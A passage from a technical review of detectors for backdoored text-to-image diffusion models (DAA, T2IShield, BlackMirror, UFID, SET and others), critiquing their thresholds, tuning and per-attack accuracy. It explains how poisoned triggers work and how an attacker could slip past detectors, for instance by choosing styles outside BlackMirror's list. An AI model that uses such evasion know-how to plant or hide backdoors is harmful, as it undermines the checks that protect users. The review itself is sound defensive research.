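| FTT | Rickrolling | VillanDiffusion | 86.4% | 71.0% | 77.5% |

Wang and colleagues call these results promising, which seems fair for FTT's F1 scores. But CDA missed 32.4% of the triggered Rickrolling prompts when trained on VillanDiffusion, compared with 11.5% when trained on Rickrolling. Both attacks replace the whole image, so a test on a different backdoor type would presumably be harder.

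FTT's F1 scores on VillanDiffusion are almost the same for the two thresholds, 76.9% and 77.5%, but the errors behind them are very different. If half the test prompts were clean, the threshold tuned on VillanDiffusion wrongly flagged about 57% of the clean ones, and the threshold tuned on Rickrolling about 11%. The first would make the detector unusable in daily work, and the second would let through 29% of the triggered prompts. Judging whether a threshold carries over to a new attack therefore requires precision and recall as well as F1.

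### DAA: attention that is slow to leave the end of the prompt

Dynamic Attention Analysis (DAA) is a white-box detector from the same research group. Wang and colleagues designed it after finding that T2IShield and UFID did badly on newer attacks, and they argue that defenders need a mechanism "agnostic to attack methods". DAA measures how the attention maps change from one denoising step to the next, information that T2IShield discards by averaging the maps over all the steps.

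The signal comes from the end-of-text token, which closes the prompt and carries a summary of it. Wang and colleagues suggest that in a clean prompt, attention starts on this token and then moves to the important words as the image forms, so the token's attention map changes faster than the average map. In a triggered prompt, the model has learned to produce a specific pattern, and attention spreads to the other words more slowly. They illustrated the difference with 1,500 clean and 1,500 triggered prompts from Rickrolling.

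That explanation, like T2IShield's, fits whole-image backdoors best. With an object backdoor, the rest of the prompt still affects the image, and it isn't obvious why attention would be slow to reach the other words. The signal might still appear for some other reason, and the test results can show whether it does.

The simpler version of the detector, DAA-I, treats each map independently. It first measures how far the map of token i moves in one step:

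ΔIᵢ(t) = ‖Mᵢ(t + 1) − Mᵢ(t)‖

Here Mᵢ(t) is the map at step t, and the bars are the Frobenius norm, the same distance between grids that FTT uses. DAA-I then compares the end-of-text token, numbered L, with the average of the other tokens, and adds up the differences over a short window of steps:

DAA-I = Σⱼ [ ΔI_L(j) − (1/(L − 1)) Σᵢ ΔIᵢ(j) ]

The outer sum runs from step t to step t + s, and the inner sum covers every token except the last. DAA-I flags a prompt if the total is at or below a threshold, which Wang and colleagues set at 0.00048.

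Suppose, with invented numbers, that the end-of-text map moves by 0.006, 0.005 and 0.004 over three steps, while the other maps move by an average of 0.003 per step. The score is 0.003 + 0.002 + 0.001 = 0.006, so the prompt passes. If a trigger slows the end-of-text map to 0.002 per step, the score is −0.003 and DAA-I flags the prompt.

DAA-S, the other version, accounts for the maps' influence on one another. At each step, it treats the maps as nodes of a graph, with stronger links between maps that are more alike. Each node's state is a number that shrinks towards zero at a set rate while its neighbours pull it towards their own states. DAA-S solves the differential equation for this process, then compares how fast the end-of-text node's state changes with the average for the other nodes. The threshold is 0.00150.

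Wang and colleagues also prove that this system of states always converges. The proof applies to clean and triggered prompts alike, so it isn't evidence that DAA-S can detect backdoors. The better evidence for the signal is that DAA-S's average AUROC fell from 87.67% to 64.34% when they replaced the end-of-text token with the marker that opens the prompt.

DAA is also fast because it needs only the first few denoising steps and can finish before the model has generated a picture. On the same graphics card, DAA-I took 0.32 seconds per prompt and DAA-S took 0.41. FTT took 3.18 seconds, including generation, and UFID took 47.22 seconds with 15 pictures per prompt.

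### New triggers from familiar attacks

Wang and colleagues tested DAA on Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion, EvilEdit, IBA and BadT2I. For each attack, they planted six backdoors in separate training runs and used four to tune the detector and two to test it. They used the tuning data to choose the thresholds and the time window.

With this split, DAA can't succeed by memorising a particular trigger. One EvilEdit backdoor draws a zebra for "tq dog" and another draws a flamingo for "aj cat", so a detector tuned on the first would still have to recognise the second. But EvilEdit creates both backdoors by using the same formula to edit the same cross-attention weights, so if that formula leaves a characteristic mark on the attention maps, the tuning data contain that mark too.

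A new attack method is a harder test than new triggers or targets, even if the backdoor type stays the same. BadT2I's dog-to-cat backdoor is the same type as EvilEdit's, but the attacker creates it by training on poisoned data. A results table that covers five attacks can look like a test on five unfamiliar threats even when only the triggers and targets are new.

All six BadT2I backdoors used the invisible zero-width space in their triggers and differed only in the objects they swapped, such as tiger to zebra or motorbike to bike. DAA's tuning data therefore already included this character, whichever two backdoors Wang and colleagues kept for testing.

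The five attacks in that version cover only whole-image and object backdoors, if IBA counts as whole-image. Neither half of the data included patch or style backdoors, so the results can't support a claim about those types.

The tuning matters a good deal for DAA-S. On the tuning data, its F1 score was 83.46% with a window that started at step 1 and had a span of 5, but 0.10% with a start at step 2 and a span of 6. The second score means the detector caught almost no triggered prompts, possibly because the threshold no longer suited the range of scores. DAA-I was steadier, with most windows giving between 79% and 83%, although one gave 42.03%. Someone with only clean prompts could use the published window but couldn't check whether it suits the backdoor in their model.

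Two further settings of DAA-S, the rate at which the end-of-text state shrinks and the strength of the links, seem to have been tuned partly on the test data. Wang and colleagues chose the values with the highest average AUROC, and the scores they list for those values match the main test results exactly. The effect is probably small, since none of the alternatives they list lowered the average AUROC by more than three points.

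### Removing the attacks that failed

Triggers don't always work, so Wang and colleagues removed failed attacks from the data. They used CLIP and BLIP, two models that compare pictures with text, and kept a triggered prompt only if both scored the picture as closer to the attacker's target than to the prompt. In *DAA*, the public code release, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply this step to both the tuning and the test data. They made the clean prompts by removing the triggers from the triggered ones, which left 6,500 of each.

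Filtering out failed triggers is reasonable because they do no immediate harm, and matching each triggered prompt with a clean version prevents a detector from exploiting differences in subject matter. But a user would also like to catch failed triggers, because they are evidence that the model is unsafe. BadT2I's dog-to-cat trigger failed about a third of the time in its original experiments, so the filter could remove a large share of the prompts from some attacks. The filtered data may be easier for a detector than real use, because a trigger too weak to change the picture may also leave a weaker mark on the attention maps.

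The rule may also be stricter for object backdoors. A picture of a cat in an umbrella still matches most of a prompt about a dog in an umbrella, so CLIP or BLIP might score it as closer to the prompt even though the swap worked. The filter would then keep the pictures in which the target was most prominent.

### How well DAA did on attacks it knew

The scores below come from the two test backdoors for each attack, after tuning on the other four.

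| Attack | Type | DAA-I F1 | DAA-I AUROC | DAA-S F1 | DAA-S AUROC |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rickrolling | Whole image | 95.72% | 98.14% | 98.96% | 99.80% |
| VillanDiffusion | Whole image | 95.16% | 99.20% | 96.51% | 99.49% |
| IBA | Closest to whole image | 56.69% | 95.11% | 66.67% | 97.54% |
| EvilEdit | Object | 75.26% | 78.07% | 74.82% | 80.19% |
| BadT2I | Object | 50.00% | 60.35% | 60.47% | 61.26% |
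| Average | | 74.57% | 86.17% | 79.49% | 87.67% |

DAA did very well on Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion and had some success with EvilEdit. It did badly on BadT2I, even though the tuning data included four BadT2I backdoors with the same invisible character. Tuning can find the best place to measure a signal, but that helps little when the signal is barely there. The doubt about whether attention should behave differently under an object backdoor looks justified, at least for BadT2I.

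Both versions of DAA had F1 scores below 66.7% on BadT2I. If half the prompts contain a trigger, a detector that flags every prompt would do better, because its 50% precision and 100% recall give an F1 score of 66.7%.

On IBA, DAA-S had an AUROC of 97.54% but an F1 score of only 66.67%, so its scores separated the two classes well but the threshold was in the wrong place. Wang and colleagues used one threshold for all five attacks, and it suited IBA poorly even though the tuning data included IBA. A threshold could easily fit an attack left out of the tuning data even less well.

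The later version of the paper, which a leading computer vision journal accepted in late 2025, covers six attacks. Its abstract reports an average F1 score of 79.27% and an average AUROC of 86.27% for DAA. The code release lists the sixth attack as PersonBA, apparently the Personalization attack, and uses the same split of four backdoors for tuning and two for testing. If the other five results stayed the same, DAA-S's AUROC on the new attack would have been about 79%, close to its score on EvilEdit. The sixth attack adds another method, but if PersonBA is Personalization, it is another object backdoor, and the set still has no patch or style backdoor.

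### Tuning on one attack and testing on the others

Wang and colleagues also tuned DAA on one attack at a time and measured its AUROC on all five. DAA-S did best after tuning on Rickrolling or VillanDiffusion, with average AUROCs of 90.26% and 90.27%. After tuning on EvilEdit, IBA or BadT2I, it did worse than DAA-I, whose results depended less on the tuning attack. DAA-I did badly on BadT2I whichever attack they used for tuning, which again suggests that the weakness is in the signal.

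The averages of about 90% include the attack used for tuning. If DAA-S scored 99.8% on Rickrolling, as in the main test, its average over the other four attacks would be about 88%, still a good result. Tuning on Rickrolling alone gave a higher average than tuning on all five attacks together, which is slightly odd.

This test probably measures less than it seems to. The tuning chose the time window and the threshold, but AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so tuning on a different attack could change the results only by changing the window. Wang and colleagues chose the window for its F1 score in the main test, so another window could easily have given a better AUROC. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a window chosen on one whole-image attack works for other attacks, but it provides no evidence about the threshold.

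Choosing the threshold is the harder part for a user. Li and colleagues, who designed SET, also use AUROC as their main measure because it doesn't require a threshold. This makes sense for comparing signals, but AUROC doesn't measure how much a poor threshold hurts detection. In the DAA experiments, for example, FTT had an AUROC of 94.12% on IBA but an F1 score of 0.71%.

Averaging AUROC over several attacks can hide this problem, because each AUROC compares triggered and clean prompts within one attack. A detector could give all prompts, triggered and clean, higher scores for one attack than for another without changing either AUROC, even if no single threshold worked for both. *When AUC Misleads*, on the related problem of detecting deepfakes, reports that average AUC consistently overestimated detectors' performance across seven datasets.

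Wang and colleagues tested whether DAA's tuned settings carry over to different base models. They tuned it on Stable Diffusion 1.4, then moved text encoders with Rickrolling backdoors into Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a heavily modified model called Realistic Vision. DAA-S stayed above 90% and DAA-I above 80% in both F1 score and AUROC, so the threshold can still work on a different model when the attack is familiar. An equivalent test for unfamiliar attacks would be to tune the threshold on one attack and report precision and recall on the others without retuning, as the T2IShield appendix did for two attacks.

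They also tested DAA against an attacker who knows how it works, by altering EvilEdit to leave the end-of-text token's vector out of its calculation. DAA-S's AUROC fell only from 85.95% to 82.83%, while the attack's success rate fell from 80% to 56%. This is encouraging, but the attack was still a variant of EvilEdit, and the AUROC again counted only the triggers that worked.

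## Check whether the detector searches only a fixed list of types

Some detectors run a separate check for each type of backdoor, so they don't rely on one warning sign that fits only whole-image backdoors. But their designers have to decide in advance which types to check for, and the detectors miss any other type unless one of the existing checks happens to respond to it.

To find the list, a reader can look for named categories in the method and in any questions the detector sends to another model. BlackMirror is the clearest case because Li and colleagues explicitly assume that the defender knows the possible types, though not which one is present. A different Li and colleagues, who designed SET, assume no knowledge of the attacker's training data, method, triggers or targets.

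### How BlackMirror works

BlackMirror relies on two expected effects of a trigger. The picture should differ from the prompt in some specific way, and the difference should persist when other parts of the prompt change. For objects, the detector works as follows:

1. A language model lists the objects mentioned in the prompt.
2. A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, lists the objects in the generated picture. It does this five times, and BlackMirror keeps the objects that appear in at least three of the lists.
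3. The language model compares the objects in the prompt with those in the picture, counting synonyms as matches. Some objects match, some are new (only in the picture) and some are lost (only in the prompt).
4. BlackMirror removes matching objects from the prompt at random and generates five new pictures from the altered prompts.
5. The vision-language model checks each new picture for every new or lost object.

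In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks for a dog in an open umbrella on a road, and the picture contains a cat, an umbrella, a road and a tree. The umbrella and road match the prompt, but the dog is missing and the cat and tree are new. The tree could easily be harmless decoration, so BlackMirror deletes "umbrella" or "road" from the prompt and generates new pictures. If the cat keeps appearing while the tree appears only sometimes, the cat is evidence of a backdoor.

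To score this, BlackMirror uses the vision-language model's confidence in its answer to a question such as "Does this image contain a cat?" For object o in picture i, the confidence is

s⁽ⁱ⁾(o) = exp(l_yes) / (exp(l_yes) + exp(l_no))

where l_yes and l_no are the raw scores that the model gives to the two answers. The stability of a deviation is the average over the N new pictures:

s_new(o) = (1/N) Σᵢ s⁽ⁱ⁾(o)

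s_lost(o) = (1/N) Σᵢ (1 − s⁽ⁱ⁾(o))

BlackMirror takes the highest score among all the new and lost objects and flags the prompt if it is above 0.999.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the confidence for the cat in five pictures is 0.9998, 0.9996, 0.9999, 0.9997 and 0.9995. The average is 0.9997, so BlackMirror flags the prompt. If the confidence for the tree is 0.97, 0.04, 0.02, 0.90 and 0.07, the average is 0.40 and BlackMirror doesn't count the tree. The threshold is very strict. If the confidence for the cat is only 0.99 in one of the five pictures, the average can't exceed 0.998.

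A backdoor therefore has to work almost every time for BlackMirror to catch it this way. BadT2I's dog-to-cat trigger worked 65.8% of the time in its original experiments. If each new picture had that chance of showing a cat, all five would show one only about 12% of the time. BlackMirror still caught about 90% of the triggered prompts in Li and colleagues' version of this backdoor, so the trigger must have worked more consistently there, at least on prompts where it had already worked once.

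Regenerating the pictures lowered the average false-positive rate from 93.06% to 15.09%. The rate was so high without this step because ordinary pictures nearly always contain something the prompt didn't mention.

### Three branches

The steps above make up the object branch. BlackMirror runs a patch branch and a style branch in parallel with it, and flags a prompt if any of the three detects a backdoor. The questions in Li and colleagues' supplementary material show how much each branch can detect.

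In the patch branch, the vision-language model checks whether any region looks "visually inconsistent, pasted, or artificially inserted". The language model checks whether the prompt calls for a patch, logo, watermark or QR code. If the results differ, BlackMirror repeats the image check on the new pictures. This branch doesn't need a description of the patch or its location in advance, so it could detect patches that Li and colleagues never tried.

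The style branch is much narrower. The vision-language model is instructed to choose from oil painting, watercolour, sketch, black-and-white, cyberpunk and pixel art, or to answer "none". If the style it chooses isn't in the prompt, BlackMirror checks whether the new pictures have it too.

The 0.999 threshold applies only to objects. For patches and styles, the model merely has to prefer "yes" to "no".

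Whole-image backdoors have no branch of their own, although they are among the four types Li and colleagues assume the defender knows about. Presumably the object branch detects them, since a fixed picture of a cat contains a cat the prompt didn't mention and lacks most of the things the prompt did mention.

### What happens with an unlisted effect

Li and colleagues' main test included two style backdoors, which both turned pictures black and white. Their second test used pixel art and oil painting. All three styles are among the six that BlackMirror can name, so the results don't show how it handles other styles.

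The Rickrolling paper gives some idea of how many styles BlackMirror would miss. In an appendix, Struppek and colleagues list 35 attributes they used as backdoor targets. Twenty are styles, and six of these correspond to BlackMirror's six names. The other 14 include Japanese woodblock prints, Bauhaus, blueprints, pop art and the styles of several painters. The vision-language model might well call an imitation Rembrandt an oil painting, which would be enough to start the check. It seems more likely to answer "none" for a blueprint, and the style branch would then have nothing to verify.

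The remaining 15 attributes are mostly details of people. The object branch could plausibly find a hat, a cigarette or a baseball bat. It is much less likely to find a smile or red hair, because a model prompted to list objects would probably output only "woman".

This gap is more serious for backdoors that change something the prompt leaves open, like those in *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2024). With these backdoors, a prompt about a doctor reading produces a dark-skinned doctor, and one about a student reading produces a sad student. The picture still fits the prompt, so a user has no obvious reason to object.

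The table below gives the likely response to several such effects. These responses are inferences from BlackMirror's questions, since Li and colleagues tested none of the effects. The two examples with dogs belong to Lin and colleagues' ObjectAdd type.

| Effect of the trigger | What BlackMirror would probably find | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint style | The style answer is "none" | Missed |
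| Style of Rembrandt | The style answer may be "oil painting" | Possibly caught |
| A zebra beside the dog | "Zebra" is a new object | Caught |
| Three dogs instead of one | "Dog" is in both lists | Missed |
| A sad student | "Student" and "book" match | Missed |
| A dark-skinned doctor | "Doctor" and "book" match | Missed |
| A bald president in a red tie | "Tie" may be a new object | Probably missed |

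In the president example, BlackMirror could detect the tie but still miss the backdoor. Naseh and colleagues made the backdoor depend on two words together, "president" and "writing", and trained the model to behave normally when only one was present. Because the picture shows a president, BlackMirror treats that word as a safe match that it can remove. Removing it leaves the trigger incomplete, so the tie should no longer appear reliably. Li and colleagues assume that matching objects are unrelated to the trigger, which is reasonable when the trigger is an invisible character but not for this attack.

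Adding a branch for mood or skin colour wouldn't fully solve the problem either. On varied prompts, the president backdoor in a larger version of Stable Diffusion gave the biased result 64.6% of the time, compared with 12.0% for the clean model. At that rate, all five new pictures would show the bias only about 11% of the time. Another backdoor made Chinese people look old in 68.8% of pictures, but the clean model already did so in 43.9%. To detect it, a defender would have to compare how often the attribute appears with how often it normally would, whereas BlackMirror checks only whether a deviation keeps appearing.

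### BlackMirror's own results

In the main test, Li and colleagues ran BlackMirror on eight backdoors.

| Attack | Type | Recall | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rickrolling, target prompt | Whole image | 100.00% | 98.04% | 4.00% |
| VillanDiffusion | Whole image | 100.00% | 80.00% | 28.12% |
| BadT2I, dog to cat | Object | 90.01% | 86.96% | 14.29% |
| EvilEdit | Object | 85.71% | 85.71% | 10.34% |
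| Personalization | Object | 95.65% | 97.78% | 0.00% |
| BadT2I, patch | Patch | 96.00% | 90.57% | 16.00% |
| Rickrolling, black and white | Style | 100.00% | 90.91% | 20.00% |
| BadT2I, black and white | Style | 96.00% | 85.71% | 28.00% |
| Average | | 95.42% | 89.46% | 15.09% |

These are good results for a black-box detector, and they cover all four types. Much of the performance seems to come from the method rather than from the vision-language model that answers its questions. A simpler detector built directly on the same model had an average F1 score of 69.32%.

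Li and colleagues write, in a passage about BadT2I and EvilEdit, that BlackMirror kept false-positive rates on object backdoors "below 5%", but their table gives 14.29% and 10.34%. The table is more reliable because its precision and recall figures are consistent with the higher rates.

The test also seems to have been smaller than described. Li and colleagues mention 200 prompts for each backdoor, half with a trigger, but the percentages in all eight rows fit 50 prompts exactly. For dog-to-cat, the percentages correspond to 20 of 22 triggered prompts caught and 4 of 28 clean prompts wrongly flagged. (The printed recall of 90.01% is probably a misprint for 90.91%.) If there were only 28 clean prompts, one more false alarm would raise the false-alarm rate by almost four points, and the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 6% to 32%.

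The split is 22 and 28, rather than 25 and 25, probably because Li and colleagues labelled a prompt as benign if its trigger failed to produce the target. Flagging such a prompt counts as an error, even though it contains a trigger. On VillanDiffusion, the figures imply 18 working triggers and 32 benign prompts, so about seven of the "benign" prompts may have contained a trigger. BlackMirror wrongly flagged nine of the 32. Its false-positive rate on prompts without triggers could have been as low as 8% or as high as 36%, depending on how many of those nine contained triggers.

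The second test used different targets for most of the attacks. The averages were similar, with an F1 score of 88.49%, recall of 90.06% and a false-positive rate of 10.96%. But when BadT2I replaced a motorbike with a bike, recall was only 52%, probably because "bike" can also mean a motorbike and BlackMirror has the language model treat synonyms as matches. The detector can therefore miss a backdoor of a listed type because of the words used for its target.

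It also matters whether the scores come from all three branches together, because a user who doesn't know the backdoor type has to run every branch and accept all their false alarms. Separate scores for the patch branch on patch backdoors and the style branch on style backdoors wouldn't show that combined false alarm rate. Li and colleagues say they ran the three branches in parallel and that any one of them can flag a prompt, so the published rates should describe the whole detector.

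The BlackMirror paper doesn't report each branch's false alarms separately. No clean prompts set off an alarm on Personalization, but 20% and 28% did on the two style backdoors. Differences between the backdoored models might explain this, or each row of results might have used only the matching branch. In the second case, the average false-alarm rates would be about 11% for the object branch, 16% for patches and 24% for styles, and running all three would wrongly flag about 43% of clean prompts, assuming independent errors. The code is public, so anyone considering BlackMirror can check by recording which branch raises each false alarm.

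### The cost of a longer list

Adding a branch for a missing type causes more false alarms. It adds little time, because all the branches use the same newly generated pictures. BlackMirror takes about 25.5 seconds per prompt and spends most of that generating pictures.

If each of t branches wrongly flags a share p of clean prompts, and their errors are independent, the combined false-positive rate is 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ.

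| Number of branches | Combined rate if each has 5% | Rate needed per branch for a combined 5% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.00% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 1.70% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 0.51% |

BlackMirror's branches probably aren't independent, since they share the pictures and the vision-language model. One odd picture could cause false alarms in two branches at once, which would lower the combined false-alarm rate. If ten branches each have a 5% false-alarm rate, the combined rate could be anywhere from 5%, if their false alarms always fall on the same prompts, to 50%, if no two branches ever raise a false alarm on the same prompt.

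The object branch has the same problem. BlackMirror checks an average of 3.14 suspicious deviations per prompt and uses the highest score, so each additional object adds another chance of a false alarm.

Making each branch stricter can reduce false positives, but it may also lower recall. On the dog-to-cat backdoor, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.999 reduced the false-positive rate from 50.00% to 14.29%. Raising it further to 0.9999 left that rate unchanged and cut recall from about 90% to 50%. Li and colleagues chose 0.999 after seeing results like these, so BlackMirror's threshold is also tuned on the attacks in its tests, even though the detector needs no training.

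### Asking an open question instead

A detector can question a vision-language model without giving it a list of attributes to choose from. Cai, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDebias*, showed a model several pictures generated from a suspicious prompt and asked it to name any attribute that appeared unusually often but wasn't in the prompt. They tested this on 17 backdoors of the kind that Naseh and colleagues introduced, including mohawks, top hats, moustaches and Nike T-shirts. The method identified the planted attribute with 91.6% accuracy from ten pictures, 78.6% from five and 68.1% from three.

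This is useful evidence that a detector can find details nobody listed in advance. It is weaker evidence that the detector can screen a downloaded model, because human annotators had first selected pictures that contained only the intended bias. The comparison with OpenBias, an earlier tool for finding ordinary biases, is also less dramatic than it appears, because OpenBias's average accuracy of 31.1% covers only the two groups of attributes, out of five, that have a score.

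An open question also raises the risk of false alarms, since almost any detail could look suspicious in a handful of pictures. Cai and colleagues therefore count an attribute only if it appears in at least three pictures and its frequency exceeds the expected frequency by more than 0.6. If nine out of ten presidents are bald and the expected share is 10%, the difference is 0.8 and the attribute counts. But if a backdoor makes every professor a woman and the expected share is 50%, the difference is only 0.5 and the attribute doesn't count. The backdoors this method finds can therefore still depend on a judgement about what is normal.

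### The case for assuming known types

Starting from a list is reasonable. Inventing an attack takes skill, while several published ones come with code, so many attackers would presumably reuse something public. A few broad categories can also cover many targets. For example, BlackMirror's object branch doesn't need to know whether the attacker's target is a cat or a zebra. When it flags a prompt, it can also name the suspicious object, which gives the user something to check.

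Recent research offers some support. In *TokenScanner*, Liu and Zhang (2026) tested a detector for backdoored LoRA files on four attack methods, including Rickrolling, which they adapted from text encoders to LoRAs, and object and style versions of the newer MasqLoRA. So attackers can adapt old methods to new file formats, and the effects of a newer method can still be familiar. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) likewise tests BadT2I, EvilEdit and Rickrolling alongside two attacks published in 2026.

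However, researchers reuse attacks to make their results comparable, so their choices aren't evidence of what attackers do. Testing on familiar attacks also doesn't imply that the defender knows the attack type. Liu and Zhang use familiar attacks in their tests, but their defender doesn't know the type.

If defenders should prepare for any attack whose method is public, they need a longer list than BlackMirror's. It should include the subtle biases introduced by Naseh and colleagues, who also published their code and put the cost of an attack at $12 to $18. Someone who wants to spread propaganda or hidden advertising may find a subtle bias more useful than a backdoor that replaces a dog with a cat.

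An attacker can reuse a published method with a different target. In Rickrolling, the attacker describes the target attribute in ordinary words, and Struppek and colleagues could plant a single backdoor in under two minutes. Someone who has read BlackMirror's list of six styles can avoid it by replacing "black and white photo" with "blueprint style", without changing the rest of the public code.

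## Read the published accuracy type by type

Comparing a detector's published results on individual attacks, rather than relying on the average, can show how much it depends on the type of backdoor. The clearest comparison is between the attacks the detector was designed around and the rest.

### How far the older detectors fall

Wang and colleagues compared DAA with three older detectors on the same five attacks. FTT and CDA, the two T2IShield tests, check whether attention maps become alike. UFID checks whether pictures stay alike when the prompt changes. The F1 scores below come from the third version of the paper.

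| Detector | Rickrolling | VillanDiffusion | EvilEdit | IBA | BadT2I | Average of first two | Average of last three |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FTT | 96.94% | 80.00% | 7.75% | 0.71% | 22.22% | 88.5% | 10.2% |
| CDA | 97.60% | 88.02% | 1.71% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 92.8% | 0.6% |
| UFID | 81.78% | 65.71% | 19.67% | 0.00% | 5.19% | 73.7% | 8.3% |

For FTT, the averages are (96.94 + 80.00) ÷ 2 = 88.5 and (7.75 + 0.71 + 22.22) ÷ 3 = 10.2. CDA, which was trained on triggered Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion prompts, fell the most, by 92 points.

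BadT2I differs from Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion in that its backdoors in this test swap objects. Age doesn't explain the fall. Wang and colleagues describe the last three attacks as the latest ones, but BadT2I dates from 2023, a year before T2IShield.

IBA complicates the comparison because it is closest to a whole-image backdoor. It uses sentence structure as the trigger and adds a training penalty to hide the traces that detectors look for. The scores on IBA therefore reflect evasion and the form of the trigger more than the backdoor type. Without IBA, the averages on the two object attacks are 15.0% for FTT, 0.9% for CDA and 12.4% for UFID, so the fall is still very large.

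### A bad threshold or a bad warning sign

An F1 score near zero can mean that the warning sign is absent, or that it is present but the threshold is in the wrong place. AUROC helps distinguish the two cases.

| Detector | EvilEdit AUROC | IBA AUROC | BadT2I AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FTT | 57.06% | 94.12% | 59.86% |
| CDA | 64.45% | 81.46% | 50.27% |
| UFID | 53.13% | 65.59% | 70.12% |

On IBA, FTT had a high AUROC but an F1 score near zero. Triggered prompts tended to have more similar attention maps than clean ones, but almost none scored below FTT's threshold of 2.5, so FTT missed nearly all of them.

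A new threshold could fix this. If the clean and triggered scores follow bell curves of equal width, then with its AUROC of 94.12%, FTT would catch about 70% of triggered prompts at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of clean ones.

CDA's AUROC on BadT2I is 50.27%, so the same procedure would catch about 5% of triggered prompts, no better than flagging 5% of all prompts at random. Changing the threshold can't fix this. The detector would have to measure something else, as GrainPS does by checking how the trigger affects object words.

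In this test, the warning sign was weak on both object attacks, and the worst threshold failures were on IBA. That fits the theory that T2IShield's warning sign is specific to whole-image backdoors.

A threshold can also fail on a whole-image attack. UFID's AUROC on VillanDiffusion was 99.36%, but its F1 score was 65.71%. Wang and colleagues used a single UFID threshold of 0.776, based on 3,000 clean prompts. In the BlackMirror measurements given earlier, the average clean prompt on a VillanDiffusion model scored 0.8167, and the average dog-to-cat prompt on a BadT2I model scored 0.7569. If the two teams' scores are comparable, a threshold of 0.776 would wrongly flag most clean prompts on the VillanDiffusion model and miss most triggered prompts on the BadT2I model.

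### DAA had a tuning advantage

Wang and colleagues tuned DAA on these five attacks but didn't retune the older detectors. They used FTT's published threshold, an already trained CDA, and a UFID threshold derived from clean prompts.

This probably explains much of DAA's lead in F1. DAA-S averaged 79.49%, compared with 41.52% for FTT, the best of the older detectors. The lead in AUROC was much smaller, 87.67% to 79.99%. On BadT2I, UFID's AUROC of 70.12% was higher than DAA-S's 61.26%. Tuning every detector's threshold on the same data would have made the F1 comparison fairer.

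Even with tuning, DAA-S's F1 score averaged 97.7% on the first two attacks but 67.3% on the other three, barely above the 66.7% a detector would get by flagging every prompt.

### BlackMirror's tests of other detectors

Li and colleagues, who designed BlackMirror, tested several other detectors on all four types of backdoor. The F1 scores below are recalculated from their precision and recall figures, because three of the printed F1 scores differ by four to six points from the values those figures give.

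| Attack | Type | T2IShield | UFID | NaviT2I |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rickrolling, target prompt | Whole image | 69.7% | 88.6% | 92.2% |
| VillanDiffusion | Whole image | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.1% |
| BadT2I, dog to cat | Object | 44.0% | 66.7% | 87.0% |
| EvilEdit | Object | 42.9% | 65.3% | 68.9% |
| Personalization | Object | 65.7% | 63.0% | 92.0% |
| BadT2I, patch | Patch | 22.2% | 68.9% | 92.9% |
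| Rickrolling, black and white | Style | 35.6% | 62.5% | 88.7% |
| BadT2I, black and white | Style | 5.9% | 71.0% | 88.4% |

T2IShield flagged clean prompts more often than triggered ones for both the patch and style backdoors. For the patch backdoor, it flagged 18% of triggered prompts and 36% of clean ones. For BadT2I's style backdoor, it flagged 4% of triggered prompts and 32% of clean ones. The style figures correspond to 1 of 25 triggered prompts and 8 of 25 clean ones, so the exact rates are uncertain.

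On the six backdoors that don't replace the whole image, UFID scored between 62.5% and 71.0%, which is about what it would get by flagging every prompt. It wrongly flagged between 38% and 68% of clean prompts. In the DAA tests, its F1 score on BadT2I's object backdoors was 5.19%. A weak signal can produce either result, depending on the threshold. A strict threshold flags almost nothing and gives an F1 score near zero, while a loose one flags most prompts and gives a score near 67%.

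A detector's accuracy on one style backdoor is weak evidence of its accuracy on other styles, because changing a backdoor's target can matter as much as changing its type. When Li and colleagues replaced BadT2I's black-and-white style with oil painting, UFID's F1 score fell from 71.0% to 23.5%, and its recall from 88% to 25%. For Rickrolling, changing the style from black and white to pixel art reduced the F1 score from 62.5% to 26.1%.

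NaviT2I, which hides one word at a time and measures the change in the model's internal activity, did well on all four types. Its weakest result was on EvilEdit, where it caught 62% of triggered prompts and wrongly flagged 18% of clean ones. Across all eight backdoors, it wrongly flagged 9.3% of clean prompts on average, compared with 15.1% for BlackMirror. The four GrainPS scores in the same comparison are probably copied, as noted earlier, so they are not an independent test.

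The detectors also seem to have been tested on different sets of prompts, so small differences between them in this table mean little. NaviT2I's percentages are consistent with about 100 prompts per backdoor, and most of T2IShield's with 50. In several T2IShield tests, including both whole-image ones, the percentages imply 35 triggered prompts and 15 clean ones. Flagging every prompt in such a test would give an F1 score of 82.4%, which is higher than T2IShield's 69.7% on Rickrolling.

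### Sentence structure as a trigger

Li and colleagues, who designed SET, compared IBA with four attacks that use explicit triggers: Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion, BadT2I and EvilEdit. The first column of figures below shows their average AUROC across those four.

| Detector | Explicit triggers, AUROC | IBA, AUROC | IBA, accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FTT | 70.5% | 40.9% | 40.1% |
| CDA | 85.2% | 5.5% | 49.2% |
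| UFID | 53.8% | 13.7% | 50.0% |
| DAA-I | 81.4% | 72.1% | 46.8% |
| DAA-S | 88.0% | 78.3% | 48.6% |
| NaviT2I | 92.5% | 54.9% | 52.1% |
| SET | 95.6% | 92.9% | 64.9% |

NaviT2I's accuracy fell from 92.5% to near chance. It looks for a single word with an unusually large effect, and a trigger based on sentence structure doesn't have to contain one. A detector can therefore handle all four backdoor types and still miss an unfamiliar trigger.

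CDA's AUROC of 5.5% on IBA is far below chance, so its scores separated triggered prompts from clean ones well but ranked them in the wrong order. Reversing CDA's rule would fix this, but it would also make CDA fail on Rickrolling, where its AUROC was 99.9%. Someone with no triggered prompts couldn't tell which rule to use.

SET kept most of its AUROC on IBA, at 92.9%, but its accuracy was only 64.9%. If its scores for clean and backdoored prompts followed bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would give about 85% accuracy at that AUROC. Calibrating on clean prompts alone, as SET does, therefore doesn't guarantee a good threshold either.

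### DAA and SET give opposite answers

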